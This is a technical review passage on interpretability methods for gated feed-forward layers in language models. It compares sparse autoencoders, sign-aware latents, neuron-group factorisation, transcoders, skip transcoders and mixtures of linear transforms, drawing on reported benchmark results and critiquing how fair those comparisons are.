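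Gemma Scope, a similar suite for the GEGLU models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, covers the same four positions and uses a threshold throughout. Latents in both suites are non-negative, so if a neuron writes in two opposite directions, the dictionary has to learn a separate latent for each. Neither training method refers to the gate. He and colleagues adapted theirs from work on GPT-4's residual stream rather than designing it for gated layers. Searching for pairs of opposed latents that both line up with one neuron's output vector would show how often the dictionaries use two latents for one neuron.

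### Latents that can be negative

The simplest way to allow negative latents is to remove the ReLU and keep the k latents with the largest absolute values, signs included. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) proposed this in *AbsTopK* and compared it with two non-negative designs, TopK and JumpReLU, on four language models. They report that it did better on seven probing and steering tasks and three unsupervised measures. They wanted one latent to represent a pair of opposite concepts, and were not trying to model gated neurons.

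Others have not fully reproduced this advantage. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that switching from TopK to AbsTopK cut reconstruction error by about 30–40% on synthetic data but increased it on activations from a language model and a vision model. It suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with the original result.

The sign-aware SAE of Wieciech and colleagues uses learned thresholds instead of a fixed k. For each latent it takes the dot product t between the input, minus an offset, and the latent's direction, then computes a gate score π = αt + β. In the simplest form, which they recommend, the latent is

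- positive if π > δ
- negative if π < −δ
- zero in between

Its size outside the zero range is a linear function of t. The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, a penalty on how far π lies outside the zero range, and a second reconstruction error that trains the gate directly. Without the last term, training failed and 98% of latents never activated.

The SAEs were trained on 250,000 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, using one middle layer of Pythia-1B and one of SmolLM3-3B. Pythia has ordinary GELU layers and SmolLM3 has SwiGLU layers. Only one of the six combinations of model and position, SmolLM3's feed-forward output, therefore tests a gated layer directly. The table shows how a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents differed from gated SAEs with 32,768 and 16,384 latents, all with about 64 latents active per token. R² is the share of variation the reconstruction explains,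 and dead latents never activate. Differences in dead latents are in percentage points.

| Model | Vector rebuilt | R², against double width | Dead, against double width | R², against same width | Dead, against same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | feed-forward output | +0.016 | −73.5 | +0.017 | −47.6 |
| | attention output | −0.008 | −34.9 | −0.008 | −26.2 |
| | residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 | +0.0001 | −1.9 |
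| SmolLM3-3B | feed-forward output | +0.022 | −82.0 | +0.013 | −51.8 |
| | attention output | −0.007 | −62.2 | −0.006 | −56.8 |
| | residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 | −0.002 | +10.2 |

The sign-aware SAE did best on feed-forward outputs, where it beat a gated SAE with twice as many latents, but most of the larger SAE's latents were dead. On Pythia's feed-forward output, the gated SAE had about 8,600 live latents at either width, while nearly all of the sign-aware SAE's 16,384 latents were live. On SmolLM3, doubling the gated SAE's width reduced its live latents from about 7,900 to 5,900 and worsened its reconstruction. The comparison therefore shows that the sign-aware SAE uses its latents better than this baseline, but not that the baseline was short of latents because it had to represent each sign separately. A TopK SAE with non-negative latents would be a more informative baseline, since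 He and colleagues rarely had trouble with dead latents in theirs.

More live latents cannot be the whole explanation either. On Pythia's feed-forward output at full width, AbsTopK had no dead latents and could use both signs, but its R² was only 0.666, against 0.711 for the gated SAE and 0.741 for the sign-aware one. This comparison does not isolate the treatment of signs, because AbsTopK also has a separately trained encoder, while the other two read and write along the same directions.

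### Whether gated layers make signs more useful

Latents trained on SmolLM3's feed-forward output use both signs more often than those trained on Pythia's, as would be expected if gated neurons that write in two directions were the main reason for signed latents. In the half-width sign-aware SAEs, 77% of SmolLM3's latents had enough activations of each sign for Wieciech and colleagues to measure both, compared with 28% of Pythia's.

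This gap fits the idea that gating matters, but other differences could also produce it. The two models differ in size and training data, and the latents' zero range started a hundred times narrower in the SmolLM3 run. The share of latents that used both signs was also higher in SmolLM3 for attention outputs (32% versus 14%), which do not come from a feed-forward layer. The share also depends heavily on the SAE's design, since with AbsTopK nearly every latent on the feed-forward outputs of both models used both signs.

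Pythia's neurons have no gate, so each can write strongly in only one direction. The signed latents behind Pythia's 28% must therefore combine contributions from different neurons, and some of SmolLM3's probably do too. A cleaner test would be to train the same SAE on the hidden activations of two models that differ only in whether their feed-forward layers have gates. Each neuron's sign is still visible in those activations.

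### What the two signs of a latent mean

The motivating example for the sign-aware SAE is a latent that is positive for "pressure too high" and negative for "pressure too low". To test how often this happens, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that used both signs. They showed two language-model judges 12 text excerpts from each side of each latent, without labels, and asked how the two sides were related.

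The judges agreed on 135 of the latents and found a coherent opposition in only two of them, or 1.5%. They judged that 64% of the latents combined unrelated concepts. The figure was almost the same, 65%, for random pairings of sides from different latents, and 59% for AbsTopK latents. The judges were only moderately consistent with each other, and both could make at least partial sense of both sides in just 36% of latents. Still, there is no sign that latents usually combine opposite concepts. One of the few exceptions had concrete, countable plurals on one side and abstract plurals on the other.

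If two unrelated concepts are equally common and have perpendicular directions, the best single line for representing both captures only half the squared length of each. Nothing is lost if the directions are exactly opposite. A gated neuron always meets this condition, because its positive and negative activations write in opposite directions along the same line. The two meanings can still be unrelated, as they are in the Gemma neuron.

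Positive and negative values of a sign-aware latent have opposite effects on the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to a high positive and a high negative value and correlated the resulting changes in next-token log-probabilities. They reversed the sign of the correlation, so 1 means exactly opposite effects. The sign-aware latents averaged 0.83. Adding and subtracting random directions of the same size gave −0.35 to −0.49, which means both edits changed the predictions in similar ways.

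They also tested pairs of latents from the gated SAE, chosen to be as nearly opposite as possible. The pairs scored between −0.38 and −0.71, and the researchers conclude that such a pair does not act as one axis. But if two latents had exactly opposite directions, raising one would be the same edit as lowering the other, and the pair should behave much like a signed latent. The low scores therefore suggest that the pairs were not close to opposite, which weakens the case that the gated SAE was wasting latents on both ends of the same axis, at least in the pairs tested.

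### Groups of neurons

The methods so far rebuild what the layer writes. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, instead factorise the hidden activations. Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, approximates the activation vector at each token as

a ≈ c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + cₖzₖ

Each z is a feature, a set of weights on neurons, and all tokens share the same k features. Each token has its own nonnegative coefficients c. The algorithm alternates between updating the features and updating the coefficients to reduce the total squared error. At each step it keeps only the largest 1% of weights in each feature by absolute value, about 143 neurons in Llama. The method has no encoder, and the coefficients show which tokens gave rise to a feature.

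Because the weights in z can have either sign, one neuron can have a positive weight in one feature and a negative weight in another. The coefficients cannot be negative, so a neuron whose positive and negative activations have unrelated meanings still needs two features, as it would in an ordinary SAE on the same activations. Shafran and colleagues chose this form because feed-forward activations often take both signs across architectures. Their equations describe an ungated layer, and they mention gating only in a footnote, so they too applied a general method to gated models.

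The experiments used two gated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and one ungated model, GPT-2 Small. The training data was tiny by SAE standards, with 200 sentences written by GPT-4o-mini, ten for each of 20 concepts. The main results use 100 features per layer. The baselines were SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same hidden activations, random latents from Llama Scope's and Gemma Scope's feed-forward output SAEs, and, for steering, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept.

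The first test measured whether each feature detects what it is described as detecting. GPT-4o-mini described each feature, and Shafran and colleagues compared the feature's direction with the activations on five new sentences that fit the description and five that did not. They took the similarity at the most similar token in each sentence, averaged it over each set of sentences, and used the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages as the score. More than three quarters of the factorised features scored above zero. Llama's layer averages ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first, which correspond to typical ratios of about 1.6 and 20. The factorised features scored higher than the SAEs of equal size and about as high as the public SAEs. Since the test compares directions, it does not use the encoders that normally determine when an SAE's latents are active.

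The second test amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. Shafran and colleagues tried both signs of every feature at seven strengths and kept the best result. The factorised features beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat the supervised method. The steering was weak in absolute terms. Combined scores in Llama, out of 2, ranged from about 0.1 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23.

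The comparison with equal-size SAEs fairly tests what each method can do with 200 sentences, but it is weak evidence about SAEs in general. An SAE with 100 latents on Llama's hidden activations has about 2.9 million weights, trained here on probably only a few thousand tokens. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of these SAEs to find good settings and acknowledge that they were unstable, with latents that were active too often or not at all. The public SAEs were trained on far more data, but they reconstruct the layer's output. The study includes no large SAE trained on the hidden activations, so it cannot show whether the advantage comes from the factorisation or from working with neurons directly. The factorisation is also untested beyond 500 features, while the public SAEs have tens of thousands.

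The method's clearest benefit is that it shows how neurons combine. In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each feature also has some neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0, while amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score and lowered most of the others. GPT-2 has no gates, so this example provides no evidence about negative activations.

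For the gated models, Shafran and colleagues factorised the features again to group narrow features under broader ones. They then measured what share of the tokens promoted by the narrow features were among the 50 tokens that the broad feature promoted most. The overlap was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated features. Some overlap is expected, because the second factorisation approximates each narrow feature as a sum of broad ones. But the method uses only neuron weights, so the overlap in promoted tokens shows that features grouped together also have related effects on the model's output.

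## Transcoders that stand in for a gated layer

The autoencoders and factorisations above reconstruct vectors that a layer has already computed, so they don't have to reproduce the multiplication inside it. A transcoder has to reproduce that multiplication because it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. But nearly all published transcoders use features that each read a single direction and cannot multiply.

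### A fixed weight times an activation

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder by two equations, in which x is a column vector:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is one feature's activation. The matching row of W_enc is the feature's encoder vector, the direction it reads, and the matching column of W_dec is its decoder vector, the direction it writes. Training minimises

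‖FFN(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error keeps the transcoder's output close to the original layer's. The other term is the same sparsity penalty as in an SAE, and λ sets its strength. A transcoder has the same form as the ordinary two-matrix layer but many more hidden units, and typically a few dozen of them are active on a token.

This form makes connections between layers easy to read. If feature i is in one layer and feature j in a later one, the direct contribution of i to j's input at the same token is

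zᵢ × (decoder vector i · encoder vector j)

Only zᵢ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed, and a researcher can compute it from the weights for any pair of features. Patching a single text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activated some later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too. The weights help answer that question because they are the same for every text.

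With SAEs placed before and after a feed-forward layer, the connection between two features has no such fixed weight, because the first feature affects the second through every neuron in between. In a ReLU layer, each neuron either passes a small change on or blocks it. A gated neuron scales the change by factors that depend on g and u, and it reverses part of the change when u switches sign. The same two features can therefore have a positive connection on one token and a negative one on the next. An accurate transcoder could thus be more useful for a gated layer than for an ungated one.

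Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from the weights by trying to identify features in GPT-2 small without seeing any text that activated them. They traced one feature's connections back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it most, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed the guess.

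They also compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the layer's output, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At equal sparsity, replacing the layer with a transcoder raised the language model's loss no more than replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction did. However, they tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, and none of these models has gated layers. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, which uses GEGLU, transcoders raised the loss more than output SAEs did. The paper notes that Gemma 2 has gated layers, unlike GPT-2, but the two studies also trained their transcoders and SAEs differently.

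### Building a product from straight lines

A transcoder with ReLU features is likely to have trouble approximating a gated layer, because the layer's neurons can grow quadratically with their input. If an input moves along a neuron's positive effective encoder so that g and u both equal t, the neuron's activation is σ(t)t², which is close to t² once t exceeds about 3. A ReLU feature with the same encoder direction is linear in t above its threshold, so the transcoder has to approximate the parabola with line segments.

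Divide the range from 0 to T into k equal pieces, and join the points on the parabola at the ends of each piece with a straight line. On a piece from a to b, the line lies above the parabola by (t − a)(b − t). This is largest in the middle, where it equals (b − a)²/4. Since b − a is T/k, the maximum error is

T²/(4k²)

The error is 25% of the largest activation, T², with one piece, 6% with two and 1% with five. Each piece needs one feature, with thresholds at 0, T/k, 2T/k and so on. A feature that has switched on stays on as t grows, so all k features are active at the top of the range, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

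The fit can be more accurate if it does not have to join points on the curve. A single feature with a threshold of 0.26T and a slope of 1.26T has an error of at most 7% of the largest activation over the whole range. Many transcoders use JumpReLU, which returns its input unchanged above a learned threshold and zero below it. The jump does not lower this error, because the best fit has no jump.

The transcoder matches the neuron's response to small input changes less accurately than it matches the neuron's output. At t = T, the parabola has a slope of 2T and the single feature has a slope of 1.26T. The transcoder's output can therefore be nearly correct while its response to a small change is only 63% as strong as the neuron's.

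Inputs can also point away from the effective encoder. If the neuron's reading vectors are orthogonal and equally long, a single ReLU feature can approximate how the neuron's activation falls as the input turns away from the encoder within the plane of those vectors. The error stays within about 4% of the peak if the feature's threshold is 71% of the input's length in that plane. But the threshold suits only one length. Halving the length cuts the neuron's peak activation to a quarter and the feature's to zero. Increasing the length by half multiplies the neuron's activation by 2.25 and the feature's by 2.7.

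RMSNorm, the normalisation step before the layer, limits this variation but does not remove it. Gemma 3 4B has an input width of 2,560, so every normalised input has a length of about 51 before the step's learned gains are applied. The dot product of that input with a reading vector of length 1 cannot exceed this length, which limits T. The transcoders in *Gemma Scope* read the input just after this step. The share of the input that lies in one neuron's plane can still range from none to all.

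Negative activations increase the number of features a transcoder needs. Like an SAE, it needs at least two features to represent a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative. In a transcoder, that means one for each effective encoder.

These steps follow from the definitions if SiLU is treated as a straight line for positive gate values, but how much they matter in a trained transcoder is conjecture. A transcoder only has to be accurate on inputs that occur in text, and a neuron that responds to a concept with about the same strength every time needs only one straight piece. Different features could also cover different parts of a neuron's range because they respond to different kinds of text. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted matching features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found that neurons with close matches usually had two, roughly one for each sign. It therefore seems uncommon,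 at least in that layer, for many features to share one direction. Training transcoders of equal size on two models that differ only in gating would directly measure how much harder the product makes a layer to approximate.

### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

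TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The transcoder includes the extra matrix W_skip because k active features can respond to changes in at most k independent directions, whereas the original layer responds to far more. W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the layer's average output, so the transcoder initially outputs that average for every input.

Paulo and colleagues trained the dictionaries on 8 billion tokens per model. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe about 500 features in each dictionary and tested the descriptions in three ways. For the detection score, the model judged which texts would activate the feature, and for the fuzzing score, whether the highlighted words in a text were the activating ones. The simulation score is the correlation described earlier, computed for only 50 features. All the dictionaries in the table have 32 active features per token.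 The last column is the rise in the language model's loss when the dictionary's output replaces the layer's.

| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 | 1.10% |
| | transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 | 1.23% |
| | skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 0.34 | 1.50% |
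| | skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 0.44 | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 | 1.60% |
| | skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders beat SAEs on every measure in all three models. The descriptions of their features also remained more accurate on texts where the feature was only weakly active. On Pythia, most of the gain in interpretability came from predicting the layer's output instead of reconstructing it, and the linear path accounted for the lower loss.

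Paulo and colleagues trained no plain transcoders on Llama or Gemma, the gated models, so the table does not show what the linear path contributes there. In *Gemma Scope*, a plain transcoder on Gemma 2 2B raised the loss more than an output SAE did, while Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoder on the same model raised it only a third as much as an output SAE. The two studies used different training methods and different SAEs, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the linear path helps substantially.

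It may seem odd that a linear path would help with a gated neuron, which has no linear part when expanded around zero. But real inputs do not average to zero. If g and u have averages ḡ and ū, then

gu = ḡu + ūg − ḡū + (g − ḡ)(u − ū)

Everything except the last product is linear in the input (plus a constant), so one matrix can represent it for all the neurons together. A single matrix could also reproduce the average shrinkage that Dam and Gopalakrishnan found when they nudged the inputs of gated layers in random directions. In a model with an input width of 2,304, such as Gemma 2 2B, 32 active features would detect only about 1.4% of a random nudge's squared length. Whether trained skip matrices do either of these things is untested, and Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of W_skip to future work.

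Adding the linear path keeps the weights between features fixed, because the path's matrix is also fixed. But it moves part of the layer's computation into a matrix with millions of entries and no labelled parts.

### Cross-layer transcoders and the public sets

Anthropic researchers introduced cross-layer transcoders in 2025 and used them to trace the question about Dallas. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each layer. When a model carries out one step gradually over several layers, a cross-layer feature can represent it as one unit instead of several nearly identical features. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tests the method on a known mechanism in GPT-2 small, which has no gates.

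For the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 features per layer, the extra decoder vectors come to about 9 billion weights, several times the size of the model. They also don't help with the product, because each feature still has a single encoder vector.

The public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B take the residual stream as input before normalisation. If the stream vector doubles in length, the normalised input and the original layer's output stay the same, but ReLU features without normalisation would roughly double. Some researchers also doubt that cross-layer features follow the model's own computation.

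Shabalin and Piotrowski list the properties of most public transcoder sets for gated models. In the table, the number of active features is an average per token, measured two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column divides the number of features by twice the number of neurons, because each neuron needs at least one feature for each sign.

| Set | Model | Features per layer | Active | Features per neuron sign |
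|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 45 | 19 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 47 | 13 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 47 | 8.5 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 41 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 3 transcoders | Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 19 | 13 |
| | Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 35 | 8.4 |
| | Qwen 3 8B | 164,000 | 44 | 6.7 |
| | Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 33,000 | 52 | 1.1 |
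| | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 53 | 4.6 |
| cross-layer | Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 9 | 0.9 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 33,000 | 7 | 2.0 |
| skip | Llama 3.2 1B | 131,000 | 32 | 8.0 |

Several of these dictionaries have few features relative to the number of neurons. The smaller Llama Scope transcoder has barely one feature per neuron sign, and the cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B has fewer than one. Some features also never activate, so the usable number is smaller. In the Gemma Scope 2 layers that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured, between 63% and 81% of features activated at least once. Features are even scarcer relative to neurons in mixture-of-experts models. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so even a transcoder with 262,144 features has slightly fewer than one per sign.

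Gemma Scope 2 uses the JumpReLU activation function, but descriptions of the other sets disagree about which function they use. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the Qwen 3 transcoders as JumpReLU, while Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, list them as ReLU. Both labels could be right, since ReLU is a JumpReLU with its threshold at zero. The Llama Scope transcoders are listed as TopK in one place and JumpReLU in another, probably because He and colleagues switched from TopK to JumpReLU after training. The choice of function can greatly affect how well a transcoder reproduces the layer's output. The skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B came with no stated activation function, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that it left 15% of the output's variance unexplained with TopK and 99% with ReLU.

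### How well the public sets work

The replacement score measures how much of a model's computation its transcoders account for. Researchers calculate it by tracing the influence of the input tokens on the predicted token. Some of this influence passes through transcoder features, and the rest passes through error terms, which represent what the transcoders failed to reproduce. The score is the fraction that passes through features, so a perfect score is 1.

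Shabalin and Piotrowski report median scores of 0.62, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.49 for Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The Qwen 3 transcoders scored 0.49 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.40 on the 14-billion-parameter model. In the larger models, at least half of the traced influence passes through error terms. The decline could come from having fewer features per neuron, but the larger models also have more layers, and each layer adds errors.

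A transcoder that captures a layer incompletely can still help researchers find directions that affect the model's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used the Qwen 3 transcoders to study sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with *an accountant*. To choose *an* over *a*, the model has to anticipate the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen found features for *accountant* that were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of *an* where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five raised it where the model had been wrong. Multiplying random features did not help.

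Hanna and Ameisen describe the connections in their circuits as exact once attention and the normalisation divisors are frozen. This exactness applies to the transcoders, but not necessarily to the gated layers they replace. The interventions are stronger evidence because they test how the features affect the model's predictions.

Mao and colleagues used the same transcoders to study how a chatbot stores and retrieves facts about its user. In Qwen 3 4B, removing the ten main features for extracting a fact changed the probability of the expected output by 0.70 more than removing ten random features from the same layers. They also report that Qwen 3 0.6B kept the same top prediction 98.7% of the time when transcoders replaced its layers. This is better evidence that the transcoders are reliable on ordinary text than on edited activations, since a transcoder can match a layer's outputs and still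 respond differently when its input changes.

### Replacements that multiply

The obvious remedy is a replacement layer with multiplication built in. In a preliminary update from Anthropic, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace features with small matrices that switch on and off:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × (UₜVₜx)

Here φ is an activation function, and each transform t has its own gate with reading vector eₜ and offset bₜ. The matrix UₜVₜ has low rank, so it reads from and writes to only a few directions. If φ is ReLU and the rank is 1, the transform is exactly a ReGLU neuron with an offset in its gate. At rank r, it is r such neurons that share one gate vector. Unlike a ReLU feature, a transform can therefore grow quadratically along one direction and can subtract as well as add.

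Lindsey and colleagues had a different motivation. Their transcoders had represented addition as a lookup table, with separate features for cases such as adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to get a sum that ends in 5. A linear transform might capture the general rule in one unit.

They trained these mixtures on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using ranks from 32 to 512. At equal numbers of active units, the smallest mixtures had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On a different, 18-layer model, the mixtures also matched the original layer's responses to small input changes better than the transcoders did. The transcoders got worse at this as they grew, while the mixtures stayed more stable.

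Comparing by active units favors the mixtures, because an active transform of rank 512 counts as one unit, the same as an active feature that reads one direction and writes one direction. The researchers did match the total number of parameters, so the gain in efficiency is real, but this does not show that the mixture is easier to understand. They also do not say whether the two models have gated layers, so the results cannot show that the product caused the gain.

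The gain in accuracy comes at the expense of the simple connections between features. A transform has no single output direction, so Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs before and after the layer and asked which transforms link their features. For a given transform, the contribution of an earlier SAE feature to a later one is

(earlier feature's activation) × (transform's gate) × (fixed weight)

Two of the three factors now depend on the text. The fixed weights were hard to interpret on their own, probably because many of them link features that rarely affect each other in practice. Transcoder weights have the same problem. Tracing specific texts worked better, although the role of some transforms remained unclear. In one case, a "France" transform linked a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which seems redundant.

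The mixture of decoders, a closely related design by Oldfield and colleagues, also switches linear transforms on and off. Its transforms have full rank and share parameters to keep the parameter count manageable. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms have narrower and clearer roles, but they have not yet compared the two designs.

A more drastic approach changes the language model itself. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes training TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model, while gradually lowering the sharpness coefficient in the gate's Swish function from 1 to 0. This took 120 million tokens, and training continued for another 280 million. At 0 the sigmoid always returns ½, so each neuron computes ½gu, the even half of its original activation. The resulting layers are exactly quadratic, so their weights describe them fully, but findings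 about the altered model may not hold for the original.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tried two designs closer to the original neurons. One keeps the ReLU features but ties each of them to a "parent" neuron. A feature can activate only if its parent's activation, for the matching sign, is among the largest in the layer. Each sign of each neuron gets 16 features, and at most four of them are eligible for the final selection on a token. The product determines whether a feature may activate, but the feature's size is still a linear function of the input. In their test on Gemma 3 4B, the unexplained share of the output's variance was only 0.026 higher than with an ordinary transcoder. This small difference suggests that features can divide a neuron's activations by kind of text.

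The other design is a full GEGLU layer trained from scratch to copy layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. With the original 10,240 neurons, the copy left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, and with an eighth as many it left 15.2%. Gated neurons can imitate a gated layer accurately without the huge width of a transcoder. But these copies had no limit on how many neurons could be active at once, so a sparse gated transcoder might not do as well. Published work appears to include few or no transcoders whose features each multiply two readings of the input, as gated neurons do.

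The copies did not always recover the original neurons, even when their outputs were accurate. At full width, only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in the copy, and at half width only 28.2% did. Neurons with the largest average squared activations were the most likely to have a match. Researchers can get a sparse stand-in made of the model's own products without training, by running the original layer and keeping only its strongest activations on each token.

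## Whether transcoders find more than the neurons already show

If the strongest neurons on each token can already stand in for a layer, a transcoder is worth training only if its features reveal something those neurons do not. Automated description scores suggest that they do. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Paulo, Mallen, Juang and Belrose, compared these scores for SAE features and neurons. In their later study, Paulo and colleagues report that the SAE features scored much higher, even when only the top k neurons on each token counted as active. They also found that transcoder features scored higher than SAE features.

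The later study drew its test texts evenly from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong. A neuron that has one clear meaning at its strongest activations but several others at weaker ones scores poorly on such a test. Whether that matters depends on which activations affect the model's behaviour. Two papers since then have argued that neurons are a better basis for analysis than these scores suggest.

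### Neurons on a benchmark for autoencoders

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated neurons with SAEBench, a suite of tests designed for SAEs. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, and treated each neuron as a feature whose direction is the neuron's output vector. In the gated models, a neuron's activation was the full product of its two branches. They evaluated one version with every neuron and another that kept only the ten with the largest absolute activations on each token.

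The table gives the averages for one middle layer in each of two gated models. The last column is for neurons in a model with random weights.

| Model | Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| | probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| | absorption | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
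| Llama 3.1 8B | description | 0.817 | – | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| | probing | 0.879 | – | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| | absorption | 0.097 | – | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

In the description test, GPT-4o describes a feature and then uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on each of 14 new texts. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only a few features. Absorption measures how much a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is represented by more specific features instead of its main one, and a lower score is better.

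Keeping only ten neurons nearly closed the gap with the SAE on the description test. But only two of the 14 texts in that test are active, so labelling all of them inactive would score 0.86, higher than any average in the table. The other two tests, absorption and probing, hardly separate trained neurons from random ones. Random neurons also had almost no absorption, and on probing they beat the top ten trained neurons in both models.

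Another test edits one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, and checks that other attributes, such as its continent, stay the same. All the methods scored at least 0.94 on leaving other attributes alone, but an edit that does almost nothing would also score well, and none of the methods changed the intended attribute more than 1.2% of the time. SAEs did better than neurons at removing a misleading cue from a classifier (0.170 against about 0.04 in Gemma), although Ye and colleagues consider that measure unstable. The similar scores are partly a sign that the benchmark does not reliably distinguish good features from bad ones.

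One of the researchers also read the ten most activating texts for each of 50 features per method in Gemma 2 2B, without knowing which method each feature came from. The number of features with a conceptual meaning was similar, at 8 for all neurons, 9 for the top-ten version, 9 for the SAE and 11 for the transcoder. But another 16 of the transcoder's features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, compared with 6 to 9 for the other methods. This gave the transcoder 27 features with a recognisable pattern, compared with 14 to 18 for the others. The margin of error is wide with one annotator and 50 features per method, but this result favours transcoders.

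Ye and colleagues treat the signs of gated neurons inconsistently. They rank neurons by absolute activation but count a feature as active only where its value is positive, so the texts for each neuron cover only one of its two signs.

The same problem affects their comparison of neurons with transcoder features. For each of the transcoder's 16,384 features, they found the neuron whose output vector had the highest cosine similarity to the feature's decoder vector. That similarity was below 0.3 for 66% of features and above 0.9 for only 3.2%. Because they used signed cosines, a feature that reproduces a neuron's negative activations, and so writes the opposite of that neuron's output vector, would count as unmatched.

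### Replacing layers with their strongest neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski avoid this problem by splitting every neuron by sign. On each token, they keep the k neurons with the largest absolute activations, where k is usually 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. They compare this pruned layer with transcoders on two measures.

The first is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With y for the original layer's output, ŷ for the replacement's output and ȳ for the average output,

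FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

where both sums run over tokens. A perfect replacement scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1. The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model, p, and those of the model with replaced layers, q:

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

This sum runs over the vocabulary. FVU weights every error in a layer's output equally, while KL divergence reflects only errors that change the prediction.

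In its 2025 work on cross-layer transcoders, Anthropic found that neurons did worse than transcoders on both fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this in Gemma 3 4B, where the pruned neurons had an FVU above 1. They then multiplied each pruned layer's output by a trained matrix, initialized as the identity. This brought KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but FVU remained much higher than theirs. The result held in other models. Adding a linear path from the layer's input lowered FVU further without improving KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

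The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction on both FVU and KL divergence, but the transcoders they compared it with were not trained to preserve the model's predictions. They took the balance between the two losses from Karvonen's 2025 work on fine-tuning SAEs, so learned dictionaries can be fine-tuned in a similar way. The correction is also large, with a matrix of about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B. A fair test would give transcoders the same matrix and the same fine-tuning.

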